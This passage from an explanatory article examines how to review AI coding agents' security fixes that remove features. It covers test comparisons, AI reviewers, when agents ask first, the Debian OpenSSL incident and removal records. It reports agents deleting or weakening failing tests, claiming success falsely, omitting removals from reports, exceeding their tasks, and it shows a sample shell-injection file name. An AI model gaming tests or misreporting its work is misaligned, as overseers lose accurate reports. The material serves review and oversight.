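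Sarker and Lahiri caught only 10% of the faulty patches when they made their inputs by altering the original attack, but 64% when an AI model designed inputs for each patch. They had made the faulty patches by introducing small errors into the developers' own fixes. An agent that deletes a whole feature should be easier to catch than one that gets a boundary wrong by one, but the experiment didn't include such deletions.

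The method can't be fully automated for the export function, because Sarker and Lahiri treat an input as harmless if the old program doesn't crash on it. The name `sales.pdf; rm -rf reports` doesn't crash the old program, so an automatic comparison would treat the deletion of the `reports` folder as behaviour to preserve. For flaws like this, a person has to decide which inputs are valid.

A difference in behavior isn't necessarily a mistake. Hu and colleagues found one in 78% of 463 pull requests, which is unsurprising because people usually change a program to make it behave differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches for ordinary bugs that had passed the usual tests. The projects' full test suites showed that 68 were wrong. Generated tests found suspicious differences from the developers' fixes in 260, most of which the full suites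 had missed. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do with the input in question.

### Can an AI reviewer do the comparison?

A language model can read the patch instead, which avoids the work of setting up two versions of a large program to run. Sarker and Lahiri had Claude Opus 4.6 read the same patches, and it caught 79% of the faulty ones and raised false alarms on 19% of the correct ones. It caught more faulty patches than running the two versions did, with about the same false alarm rate.

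The instructions probably mattered. The model had to describe an input, the path it takes through each version, and the resulting difference, rather than just declare a patch good or bad. Sarker and Lahiri noticed that it invented problems much more often without this requirement. They later turned its descriptions into real inputs and ran the harmless ones. The versions differed in about 65% of cases, so roughly a third of the model's claims were wrong when tested.

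AI reviewers have done worse when asked for an overall verdict. Wei and colleagues gave older models both the patch and the official fix and asked whether the patch was valid. The models often overlooked syntax errors, and patches that merely looked like the official fix misled them. The grader in 1Password's study also missed most copies of an error that the official fix contained.

A reviewer can usefully ask an AI to suggest test inputs and then run them. If the AI claims that diff B breaks accented names, a test with `café.pdf` can confirm or refute that in seconds. The reviewer should be more careful when the AI finds nothing, because the AI reviewer in Sarker and Lahiri's experiment missed about a fifth of the faulty patches.

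### When the old test ought to fail

Sometimes the old behaviour was itself the vulnerability. Suppose the reporting tool has a test that exports `sales-$(date +%F).pdf` and expects today's date in the file name. Diff A makes this test fail. The agent might then delete the test, which looks like an attempt to hide lost functionality, or restore the shell so that the test passes, which would be much worse because it brings back the vulnerability.

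Correct fixes by human developers have the same effect. Before developers fixed another flaw in OpenSC, the program sometimes ignored an error and carried on. Their fix makes it stop and report the error, even where carrying on had never caused a crash. Sarker and Lahiri's method flags this as a change in behaviour, and a person has to recognise it as an improvement.

A reviewer can judge a failing test by asking whether any safe version of the program could pass it. A safe version can export `café.pdf`, as diff A shows, so if that test fails, the patch is at fault. No safe version can pass a test that expects a command in a file name to run, so that test has to change. The date trick falls between these cases. A program could fill in the date without a shell, so the owner has to decide whether the trick is worth rebuilding as a proper feature.

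When a test has to change, the agent should normally reverse what the test checks instead of deleting it. The new test would check that `$(date +%F)` appears in the file name exactly as the user typed it. If the agent deletes the test, a later change could bring the flaw back unnoticed.

An agent can also weaken a test without deleting it, for example by marking it as skipped, taking `café.pdf` out of a list of inputs, or changing the test so that it accepts an error as a success. The simplest protection is to run the old tests on the new code before looking at the agent's version of them. Each failure then needs an explanation. In *P2Patch*, two people independently review every patch that passes the automatic checks. They look for deleted or bypassed tests, unintended changes to what the program does, and weakened security checks.

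To decide whether a change was intended, a reviewer needs a statement of what the patch was supposed to do. Hu and colleagues use Testora, a tool that compares each difference in behaviour with the pull request's description. That works well if a person wrote the description before the change. If the agent wrote it afterwards, it may describe the loss of functionality as intended, so the original request is a better standard.

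### What experts saw that the tests didn't

An agent that proposes removing functionality may report that it tried to repair it and failed. The reviewer then has to judge whether a better repair exists, and passing tests are a poor guide to that.

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, compared their agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities. Both agents used GPT-5.2. To count as a success, a patch had to stop the original attack, pass the project's tests and withstand every variant of the attack that a fuzzer could find in 12 hours. The two agents did about equally well, with Kumushi succeeding on 85.4% of the vulnerabilities and Codex on 86.0%.

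The researchers then recruited eight graduate students with experience in security research. Three of them assessed each pair of patches without knowing which agent had written which. They worked out the cause of the flaw themselves, then judged whether each patch repaired that cause or only prevented the crash. On the 144 vulnerabilities where both agents had passed the automatic checks, the students preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, with 37 ties. If the agents were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

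For example, in libsndfile, a library for reading audio files, a malformed file could declare a block size that made the program write past the end of its memory. Kumushi's patch rejects such a file when the program opens it. Codex had identified the same rule about block sizes, but it left most of the rule out of its patch and limited individual writes instead. The experts considered this a fix for the symptom.

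The better patch in this case is the one that accepts fewer inputs. Its restriction does no harm because no valid file breaks the rule, whereas a rule that rejected `café.pdf` would block a valid file name. So a reviewer who finds a new restriction still has to check whether it rejects any legitimate input.

The comparison may favor Kumushi. Its prompt included guidelines on what makes a good fix, which Codex's prompt lacked, and Kumushi cost about $4 per vulnerability, while Codex cost less than $1. Agreement among the experts was also only moderate. These problems mainly make it less certain which agent is better, and do little to weaken the finding that the two scored the same on automatic checks while experts saw a difference.

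The experts judged how thoroughly each patch repaired the flaw, so the result doesn't show that they would have noticed a missing feature. They did notice edits unrelated to the flaw in 22% of Codex's patches and 28% of Kumushi's. Such edits are worth checking in a review, because there is no security reason for anything they remove.

Expert review takes about 16 minutes per patch, according to Wang and colleagues, so a team that receives 30 patches a day would need one full-time reviewer. It would be sensible to reserve expert review for patches that remove something, change a test, or behave differently on valid inputs. Some bad patches would still get through, since the automatic comparison misses about a third of them.

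The reviewer can save time by asking the agent to provide the repair it abandoned and the test that repair failed. An agent that proposes diff D for the export function would have to show why diff A isn't good enough. If it never tried diff A, the reviewer can try it in a few minutes and see that the exploit test passes and `café.pdf` still exports.

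## Should the agent remove, or ask first?

By the time a reviewer reads a patch, the agent has decided what to remove and may have built the rest of the change around that decision. On a live system, there may be no reviewer. Asking first avoids these problems, but it takes somebody's time and leaves the danger in place until they answer.

### What AI developers tell their agents

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document the company revised on 29 October 2026, describes how its models should behave. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects, meaning consequences beyond what the user asked for, if they burden the user much more than the request naturally implies or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes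 a related rule that the model should state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed.

By that standard, "make this safe" isn't permission to delete an export function. Someone who asks for a repair doesn't expect to lose the feature, and the accountants who use it never made the request. But the rule wouldn't stop an agent that regarded the deletion as the task itself rather than a side effect.

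*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more helpful passage, under which a model may raise consequences the user has overlooked but shouldn't guess what the user would choose after thinking it over and then act as if the user had chosen it. So an agent has to ask before deleting something, even if it is fairly sure the owner would approve.

The October revision also lowered the authority of the side-effects rule, so that a user can now explicitly override it. Previously, no instruction could. Mowshowitz is sad about the change, but reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. It could matter for removals, because the user often doesn't own the functionality being removed. A developer who wants an alert gone by Friday can now tell the agent to ignore side effects, and other people will lose the alert.

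In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) asked for an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The agent had to stay within this scope even if going outside it seemed best for the user. Taken literally, that rules out deleting a feature for the user's own protection unless the user had agreed to deletions. In the same version, OpenAI favoured steps that are easy to reverse. For instance, an agent asked to clear out old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead of deleting them.

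Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It asks Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and to flag a plan that looks mistaken while respecting the decision of whoever is in charge. One of its examples, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), is that Claude shouldn't write code in a different programming language from the one the developer requested. Removing an export function without replacing it seems a bigger departure than switching languages.

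The constitution also says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). An agent breaks this rule if it knows it has only deleted the export feature but reports that it has repaired it. An agent that sincerely believes the deletion is a complete fix doesn't break the rule, although the user is just as badly informed. Claude also doesn't have to give its reasons for declining part of a task. Withholding them may be sensible when a request is dangerous, but an owner can't judge a removal without them.

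Published instructions for coding tools are more concrete. In 2025 OpenAI told its Codex agent to keep changes minimal, to mention unrelated bugs without fixing them, and never to run commands that throw away work unless the user had requested or approved them. Google told its Gemini CLI agent to confirm with the user before taking significant actions beyond the clear scope of the request. Sample instructions in Anthropic's prompting guide for developers encourage local, reversible actions such as editing files, and tell the agent to ask before deleting files or branches.

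All three companies want agents to stay within the request and to be careful with anything hard to undo. They differ more on reporting. Anthropic wants Claude to be open about what it did and didn't do, while Google instructed Gemini CLI in 2025 not to summarise its code changes unless the user asked. Leaving out the summary is fine after a spelling correction, but if the agent has removed a feature, the user might not find out for weeks.

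The main gap concerns what counts as reversible. Under Anthropic's sample instructions, an agent should ask before deleting the whole file that contains the export function, but it may delete just the function without asking, because that is an ordinary edit. Wynter's deletion check also missed deletions inside a file. An edit is easy to reverse on the day the agent makes it, but much harder once the new version has shipped.

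### A rule for deciding

An agent doesn't need to ask about diff A, because hardly anyone will miss what it removes. The rule below is for cases where the agent has found no adequate repair and is considering a removal. It should ask first if

chance the removal is unwanted × cost of an unwanted removal > cost of interrupting + harm expected while waiting

The left side is the agent's expected loss from going ahead without asking, and the right side is the loss from asking. The following two cases use invented figures.

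In one case, the agent is working on an unreleased branch, a separate copy of the code. It plans to delete the option that lets users run their own command after an export. There is a 40% chance that the owner wants to keep this option, and a mistaken deletion would cost $1,500, mostly in developers' time to find out what happened and rebuild the work that depended on it. Asking takes ten minutes of somebody's time, worth $20. Waiting does no harm, because no attacker can reach the code.

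In the other case, attackers are using the same option on a live server and doing $5,000 of damage an hour. The owner is asleep and will take two hours to answer. The agent can switch the option off and back on with a setting. If the owner would rather have kept it on, two hours without it costs users $600.

| | Unreleased branch: delete | Attack in progress: switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the removal is unwanted | 40% | 30% |
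| Cost if it is unwanted | $1,500 | $600 |
| **Expected cost of acting now** | **$600** | **$180** |
| Cost of interrupting | $20 | $200 |
| Harm expected while waiting | $0 | $10,000 |
| **Cost of asking first** | **$20** | **$10,200** |

On the branch, asking is clearly better, and it would be even if the chance of a mistake were only 2%. Asking is still better if a reviewer would check the deletion. If the reviewer catches nine in ten mistakes, and undoing each of those costs $100, the expected cost of deleting the option without asking falls to $96, which is still more than the $20 cost of asking.

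During the attack, the agent should switch the option off and report it immediately. It should apply the rule to the mildest action that stops the harm. With $10,200 on the other side of the comparison, the rule would also allow deleting the code, but deletion would protect nobody any better, and a mistaken deletion costs more to undo than a mistaken setting. Once the option is off, waiting costs very little, so under the same rule, the agent should ask before deleting the option for good.

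If an agent switches off features whenever it sees signs of an attack in the logs, an attacker can cause an outage by creating those signs. Switching off a feature also needs approval, like any other removal. The owner can address both problems by deciding in advance which features the agent may switch off, on what evidence, and for how long.

An agent will often underestimate the chance that a removal is unwanted, given how readily the agents Ji and colleagues tested went beyond their tasks. It would be safer for the owner to set that probability, for example at 50% for any feature in released software that the request doesn't name for removal. The agent would then only have to estimate how bad each possible outcome would be, and for a feature people use, those estimates would nearly always favor asking.

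### Doing part of the work without asking

Often the agent can do something useful straight away and leave only the removal for later.

The agent can make the safe repair and propose the removal separately. In File Browser's hook runner, for example, an agent could quote file names properly in one pull request and propose disabling the feature in another. The owner could then accept the quoting right away and take longer to decide whether to disable the feature. If both changes are in one pull request, the owner has to either accept the removal to get the repair or delay the repair while they discuss the removal. Lunn's separate patches for the Linux drivers had the same advantage.

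The agent can also put the feature behind a switch, one of the options between repairing and deleting it. This is most useful when waiting is dangerous. The switch should have a date for someone to review it.

The third possibility is to leave the code alone and report the problem. This is usually right when the agent notices a danger while doing something else. For example, an agent that is correcting the spelling in a help page and sees that export calls the shell should tell the user and continue with the spelling. Both Codex's instructions and Claude's constitution recommend roughly this for unrelated bugs. If the project is public, the report should go to the maintainers privately, since attackers could use a public report to find the flaw.

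### When nobody can answer

Many agents run overnight or start automatically when a scanner raises an alert. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic's constitution says that waiting for people can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests finding a way to ask someone, making choices clear and reversible, and continuing with other work. It also says that the moment just before a destructive action is generally when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

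While the agent waits for an answer about a removal, it should leave the feature in place and finish everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It can prepare the removal as a draft that nobody can merge by accident, with its question at the top, and leave the security alert open. If the project blocks releases while alerts are open, the vulnerable version won't ship. The final report should say plainly that the agent hasn't fixed the problem.

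The agent shouldn't treat silence as approval. It also shouldn't get around a ban on deletion by having a second agent delete the code, which the new Model Spec forbids, according to Mowshowitz. The one exception is an emergency in which the owner has already allowed the agent to switch the functionality off.

Asking first will leave some holes open overnight that an agent acting without approval would have closed. But an agent that is refused permission can sometimes fix the problem another way. In Wynter's earlier study, agents that couldn't get approval to delete files nearly always repaired the code instead.

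Agents should follow these rules even when they believe they're in a test. Under the new Model Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. As the PocketOS incident suggests, work in a test environment can affect live data.

### Do agents notice that they should ask?

A rule for asking is useless if the agent doesn't notice that anything is unclear. Wu and Fard (2025) tested this in *HumanEvalComm* by making 164 short programming problems ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The models responded with code instead of a question more than 60% of the time. The models were older, and a wrong guess would not have harmed any user, so the result mainly suggests what models do by default.

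*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real work. It uses bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 problems in open-source Python projects. Agents attempted the full reports, shortened versions with many details removed, and the shortened versions with a simulated user who had read the full report and could answer questions. Being able to ask raised the success rate by up to 74% over the shortened reports alone. This gain came when the researchers had the agents ask, so it shows how valuable answers can be but doesn't show that agents know when they need one. In fact, the agents were poor at telling complete reports from incomplete ones.

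*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tried to improve how well agents notice missing information by giving that job to one agent and the coding to another. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the shortened problems, while a single agent that could also ask questions solved 61.2%. The pair also asked most of its questions on the harder problems. This suggests that an agent concentrating on a fix may not be the best judge of whether to stop and ask. A separate check used only to detect whether a change removes anything might work well for the same reason, and its job is easier because it can compare the code before and after.

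An agent may notice that it lacks information and still not ask a useful question. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that each lacked one fact and asked them to pick the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning puzzles. Some models could solve the complete version of a puzzle but couldn't identify what was missing from the incomplete one.

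These experiments probably make asking look easier than it is, because the simulated user is always available, never gets annoyed and knows the answer. A real user may not know whether anybody needs the feature the agent might remove. The experiments also counted solved problems rather than lost features, so they don't show how many unwanted removals asking would prevent.

### If people just press "y"

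Frequent questions may teach people to approve everything. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Model Spec that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

*One Small Bug* (Nesbitt, 2026) makes the same point as satire. A user asks a coding agent for a button that exports invoices. The agent adds it, mentions a small bug nearby and offers to fix that too. The user types "y". Each fix uncovers another security problem, and the user types "y" each time the agent offers to fix it. Eventually the agent recommends shutting down production until somebody has rebuilt an admin panel, and the user types "y" again. The agent asks permission at every step, and every danger it mentions sounds plausible, but it asks about shutting down production in the same tone as it asked about a missing row in a table.

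In 2026 Anthropic reported that people approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. People may be approving carelessly, or the agent may mostly propose reasonable things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So some people who stop approving each step still watch and step in when something looks wrong. That works less well for removals, because a deleted function may not look wrong as it scrolls past.

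The objection is right that a question has no value if nobody reads it. We can account for this by multiplying the left side of the rule by the share of unwanted removals that the question would prevent. On the unreleased branch, if the user reads only one question in five and approves the rest, asking is worth $120 instead of $600, which is still more than the $20 it costs.

Asking trivial questions makes people more likely to ignore important ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten trivial questions a day cut the share of questions people read from 80% to 20%. The one important question that day then loses $360 of its value, so each trivial question costs $36, in addition to the cost of the interruption. Asking about everything is therefore less cautious than it seems.

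The agent should ask about each removal separately, in a prompt that looks different from a request to run the tests. An agent proposing several removals can send them together at the end of the day, with a separate decision for each. It also helps to offer options such as "switch off for everyone", "limit to administrators" and "leave on", because the user can't answer with a reflexive "y". If the user closes the window without choosing, the feature should stay.

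Browser warnings give some reason to think that a warning's design affects whether people heed it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million of them. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. The two browsers have different users, so design may not explain the whole gap, but many people evidently stop at a warning.

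### The question that broke Debian's keys

Sometimes the person asked does read the question, and the answer is still a disaster. In 2006 Kurt Roeckx looked after OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for Debian, a free operating system based on Linux. Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, kept producing warnings about programs that used OpenSSL. They were apparently relying on memory that nothing had filled yet. Roeckx traced the warnings to OpenSSL's random number generator, where this line appeared in two places:

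```c
MD_Update(&m, buf, j);
```

The line mixed the contents of `buf` into the generator's internal state. In the function that returns random numbers, `buf` was the space for the result and often held leftover data, which the generator didn't need. In the function that adds input to the generator, `buf` held the unpredictable data that makes encryption keys impossible to guess.

On 1 May 2006 Roeckx wrote to an OpenSSL mailing list, quoted both lines and proposed commenting them out. Roeckx admitted, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator), but thought the generator might receive somewhat less randomness. Ulf Möller, an OpenSSL developer, replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Roeckx then removed both lines from Debian's version.

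The warnings stopped, and programs still produced working keys. But the only thing that still varied from one key to the next was the process number, which the operating system gives to each running program and which normally went no higher than 32,768. That left only about 32,768 possible keys of each type and size on a given kind of computer. An attacker could generate them all in advance and try each one.

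Luciano Bello, another Debian developer, discovered the problem, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. By then Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian had copied the change. Putting the missing line back was easy, but people also had to find and replace every key that an affected computer had generated in the meantime, including keys since moved to other machines. Reversing the edit did not undo its consequences, which is a good reason not to let an agent skip asking just because it is only editing a file.

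Roeckx asked somebody who knew the code before removing anything, as most advice to agents recommends. Under the rule above, asking was clearly right, since the warnings were a nuisance and a mistake in a random number generator can be catastrophic. But asking didn't prevent the mistake. Roeckx presented the change as a debugging matter, and Möller answered it as one, perhaps thinking of a developer's test build rather than a version for every Debian user. The two lines also looked identical, and the message discussed them together, although only one could be removed safely. OpenSSL already had a build option that left that one out, so the request may have sounded routine.

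### What the question has to contain

A person deciding on a removal needs to know:

- exactly what the agent wants to remove, with a separate explanation of what each part does
- where the change will take effect, and for whom
- what could go wrong if the removal is a mistake
- what could go wrong if the feature stays, and how soon
- which milder changes the agent has tried or considered
- what the agent doesn't know
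- what will happen if nobody answers.

For the user-written commands in the reporting tool, a good question might look like this:

> I propose turning off "run a command after export" by default for all customers in the 14 May release. Anyone with an account can use it to run any command on the server and read other departments' reports. I confirmed this with an ordinary test account, but have seen no sign of an attack so far. Last month, 11 of 40 accounts used the feature, mostly to copy PDFs to the archive. Those copies would stop without an error message, so reports could be missing at the year-end audit. I don't know whether customers' own scripts depend on it. We could instead limit it to administrators, which would take an hour, or replace it with a fixed "copy to archive" button, which would take two days. Better quoting wouldn't help, because users are meant to choose the command.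 Until you answer, I'll leave the feature on and the alert open.

An owner can read that in a minute and may well choose the archive button, an option they would never have seen in a plain "Disable insecure command hook?" The missing audit reports are the most important detail. Roeckx didn't include a comparable detail in the message, such as a warning that keys might become guessable, and couldn't have written one without first finding out what the two lines did. If an agent can't describe the worst plausible result of a removal, it should go back and read the code before asking anyone.

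The agent also has to check what the answer approves and whether the person giving it has the authority to do so. "Fine if it helps with debugging" gives approval only for debugging. If the reply to the question above were "sure, nobody likes that alert", the agent should ask once more whether the owner accepts that the archive copies will stop, because the reply mentions only the alert.

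## What must be written down?

A removal record keeps the reasons for an approved removal in one place for people who will read it at different times. Without it, those reasons are scattered across the agent's question, the owner's reply and a few test runs, and hardly anybody could piece them together a month later.

The reviewer reads the record of the removal before the merge, to decide whether the change is worth the lost functionality. A user may look for it after an update, when something like an export button is missing and they want to know whether that is a bug and what to do instead. A maintainer may need it years later, when somebody asks for the feature back and everyone involved in the decision has left. The maintainer may well give that request to another agent, which can find out about the decision only from what was written down.

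### The minimum contents

A record should cover at least:

- what no longer works
- the danger, and the evidence for it
- the milder repairs the agent tried, and why they failed
- who loses something
- how to restore or replace the feature
- who approved the removal.

The first item should describe what people can no longer do, because an accountant wouldn't understand "deleted `export()`". This description also covers losses that automatic checks miss, as when agents in Wynter's experiment deleted validators from inside a file. A line such as "the program no longer rejects malformed data" would have alerted a reviewer.

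An incomplete list can mislead, though. In another of Wynter's pull requests, the checker reported only one of four broken function calls. In four of five runs, the smallest model fixed only that call, although it had repaired the whole defect every time without the checker. A reviewer could similarly mistake a partial list of losses for a complete one, so the agent should also list what it didn't check.

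*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives good advice on evidence. A claim should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. One agent in the study reported "All clean" after keeping only a line of output that showed a code check had run. With the right evidence, a later maintainer can repeat the attack and find out whether the danger still exists.

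Listing failed repairs saves the next person from trying them again. Recording that no repairs were tried is also useful, because the reviewer then knows that the removal is premature.

If the agent found no users, it should state where it looked. If the patch that deleted the 3c509 driver had listed the places searched, somebody might have remembered Rozycki's message.

Following instructions to restore a removed feature also restores the security hole, so the instructions need a condition, such as "only with a different PDF program". A record of approval needs the approver's name and the scope of what they approved, since Möller's agreement to the OpenSSL change covered debugging and perhaps nothing more. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they valued clear statements of ownership when reviewing pull requests written by AI, which is understandable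 because people want somebody they can ask. These are stated preferences, not observed behaviour.

The record should also be short. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that rejection of agents' pull requests was more strongly associated with complexity and verbosity than with explicit security topics. Long descriptions may simply accompany complicated changes, but a busy reviewer is more likely to read a short record than a long one.

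### A model entry

Diff A makes deletion unnecessary in the original example, so suppose the team has already applied it and then finds a second flaw: `make-pdf` runs commands hidden in the text of a report. Its developers have abandoned the program, and few people export reports any more. The entry might read:

> **Version 4.1 removes PDF export.** The Export button and the `export()` function no longer work, but users can still view and print reports. We removed export because anyone who can edit a report can hide a command in it, and the server runs that command when somebody exports the report. We confirmed this on version 4.0.2 under Linux, using an ordinary account, but haven't tested Windows. We found no attacks in the logs since January. Passing the file name separately doesn't help, because the command is in the report, and our text filter stopped only 5 of 9 test attacks. An opt-in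 setting would expose every installation that used it. Replacing `make-pdf` would work but take three weeks, and the owner decided against it. In April, 3 of 40 accounts exported a report. Customers' own scripts may also call `export()`, but we can't see those. Users can choose "Save as PDF" in the browser's print window instead, but scripts have no replacement. Developers can restore export by reverting commit 8c41f2e, but only with a different PDF program that passes `test_report_text_cannot_run_commands`. Ana Ruiz, owner of the reporting tool, approved the removal for all customers on 6 May.

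The description "improved security" would be accurate, but a reviewer who read nothing else wouldn't know that anything had been removed. A user would report the missing button as a bug. A maintainer would find the request reasonable and restore the old function from version control, along with the flaw. "Removed insecure PDF export" would be much better, though the maintainer would still have to rediscover what was insecure about it.

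An owner who wants an entry like this will usually have to ask for it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the instruction files that popular GitHub projects write for agents. Of 1,345 files with rules about pull request descriptions, 27.2% required a test plan or other evidence of checking. Only 8.6% required a note on breaking changes or migration, and 5.4% asked for risks, limitations or unverified points. An AI model did the sorting with little human checking, so the percentages are rough.

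### Do agents describe their changes accurately?

AI developers ask their agents to be honest about their work, but that doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They published the study in January and scored each description with a formula:

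score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. The scope part measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed. The file-type part measures whether files of the kinds the description mentions were changed, and the task part measures whether its wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. A total below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

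By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch, with rates from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true share is probably higher. Two people labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the score caught only 55% of the mismatches they found, while 74% of the pull requests it flagged did have one. If those proportions held for the whole collection, the share would be about 2.4%.

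The researchers also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45.4%, the description included changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was unfinished or boilerplate text. Omissions, which matter most for removals, were the most common type in pull requests that restructured code, at 40.5%.

But the score would probably miss a typical silent removal. Suppose an agent submits diff D with the description "Fixes command injection in report export". The description's length suits a small change, and the file type and kind of task are right, so it would score well without mentioning that export is gone. The 1.7% therefore doesn't measure how often agents remove functionality without mentioning it.

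Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Accepted pull requests with a serious mismatch took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. These figures measure waiting time, not time spent reviewing, and the mismatched pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments.

Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the study's figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest. Some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and labels such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Maintainers would reject an empty change even if its description were accurate. Mismatched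 pull requests were still less likely to be accepted after Gong and colleagues allowed for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but this doesn't prove that reviewers were reacting to the description.

### Why other studies found good agreement

Two other studies from January 2026 report more favourable results, partly because they measured something else. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They used language models to represent the meaning of each text as numbers, then measured how close the numbers were, with 1 as the closest match. One such measure averaged 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

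Ogenrwot and Businge didn't include rejected pull requests in their sample, which would exclude most of the serious mismatches in the other study. They also don't report what score an unrelated description and diff would get, so it's hard to know how good 0.94 is. The bigger problem for removals is that they stripped the plus and minus signs from the diffs before the comparison. Adding an export function and deleting it then produce the same text, so "adds PDF export" would match the deletion just as well.

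Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, studied commit messages, the short notes attached to each saved step of a change. They had a model write a message from the code alone and compared it with the real one. Agents' messages matched the model's more closely than people's did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. For whole pull requests, agents scored slightly lower than people, 0.86 against 0.88. But that score compares the description with the commit messages, not with the code, so a deletion that an agent left out of both would not lower it.

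All three results can be true. Agents usually write about the right code, and a small share of their descriptions are badly wrong. None of these measures would reliably catch one missing sentence about a lost feature.

Yang and colleagues checked more closely and found far more errors. They compared individual claims in 435 work reports with logs of what the agents had done, and 37.24% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The reports came from conversations that developers had chosen to share, so the rate may differ elsewhere. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims, 69.3% overstated success. One agent updated a form, saw the build pass and reported "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still needed the change.

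Even this method is designed to find false statements rather than omissions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes an example in which an agent deletes two failing tests and then reports "all tests pass now", without mentioning the deletion. It is therefore safest to list "what no longer works" from the diff and a comparison of the two versions. The reviewer can then check the agent's account against that list.

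### Does a better description help?

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 675 pull requests in April. An automatic classifier labeled 70.4% of the 2,823 commit messages in those pull requests as explaining both what had changed and why, but it didn't check whether the explanations were true.

Better messages had no consistent effect on acceptance. Overall, 45.6% of good messages belonged to accepted pull requests, against 58.0% of poor ones, partly because OpenAI's Codex wrote few good messages but had most of its work accepted. Codex's good messages belonged to accepted pull requests more often than its poor ones (95.8% against 88.5%), while Devin's did so less often (36.9% against 54.0%).

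Maintainers had closed 219 of the pull requests without merging them. They gave no explanation in 38.8% of these cases, and another 12.3% had been inactive. Bugs or broken interfaces, the category closest to lost functionality, accounted for 10.5%, and poor design for 5.9%. Because so many reasons are missing, it is unclear how often a bad description contributed. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists changes that don't fit the title or description among maintainers' reasons for marking work as slop, but most of the marked pull requests had no comment. A maintainer who rejects a removal should leave at least a line of explanation, or the next agent may propose it again.

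*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that well-structured pull request descriptions were associated with faster responses. Codex used the most headings and lists, and half of its closed or merged pull requests were finished within 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Hardly anyone reads and judges a change that fast, so the speed probably reflects how people use Codex more than how it formats text. There is therefore little evidence that a good record gets a change accepted sooner. A stronger reason to write one is that users and later maintainers need it.

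### Where the record belongs

No single place reaches everybody:

| Place | Main readers | What to put there |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Reviewers | The full entry |
| Changelog, the list of changes in each release | Users | What no longer works, who loses something, what to use instead |
| Security advisory, a public notice about a vulnerability | Administrators, and projects that build on the software | The danger, the affected versions, how to protect a version that can't be updated yet |
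| Comment or test in the code | Later developers and agents | Why the feature is gone, and when it would be safe to restore it |

The changelog should use the users' words, because an accountant will search for "export", not a vulnerability number. It should cover narrowed features and changed defaults as well as removals. If the removal isn't urgent, the notice can come first, as browser makers' notices do. An advisory makes sense only if there is a vulnerability to report, so deleting an unused feature as a precaution doesn't require an advisory.

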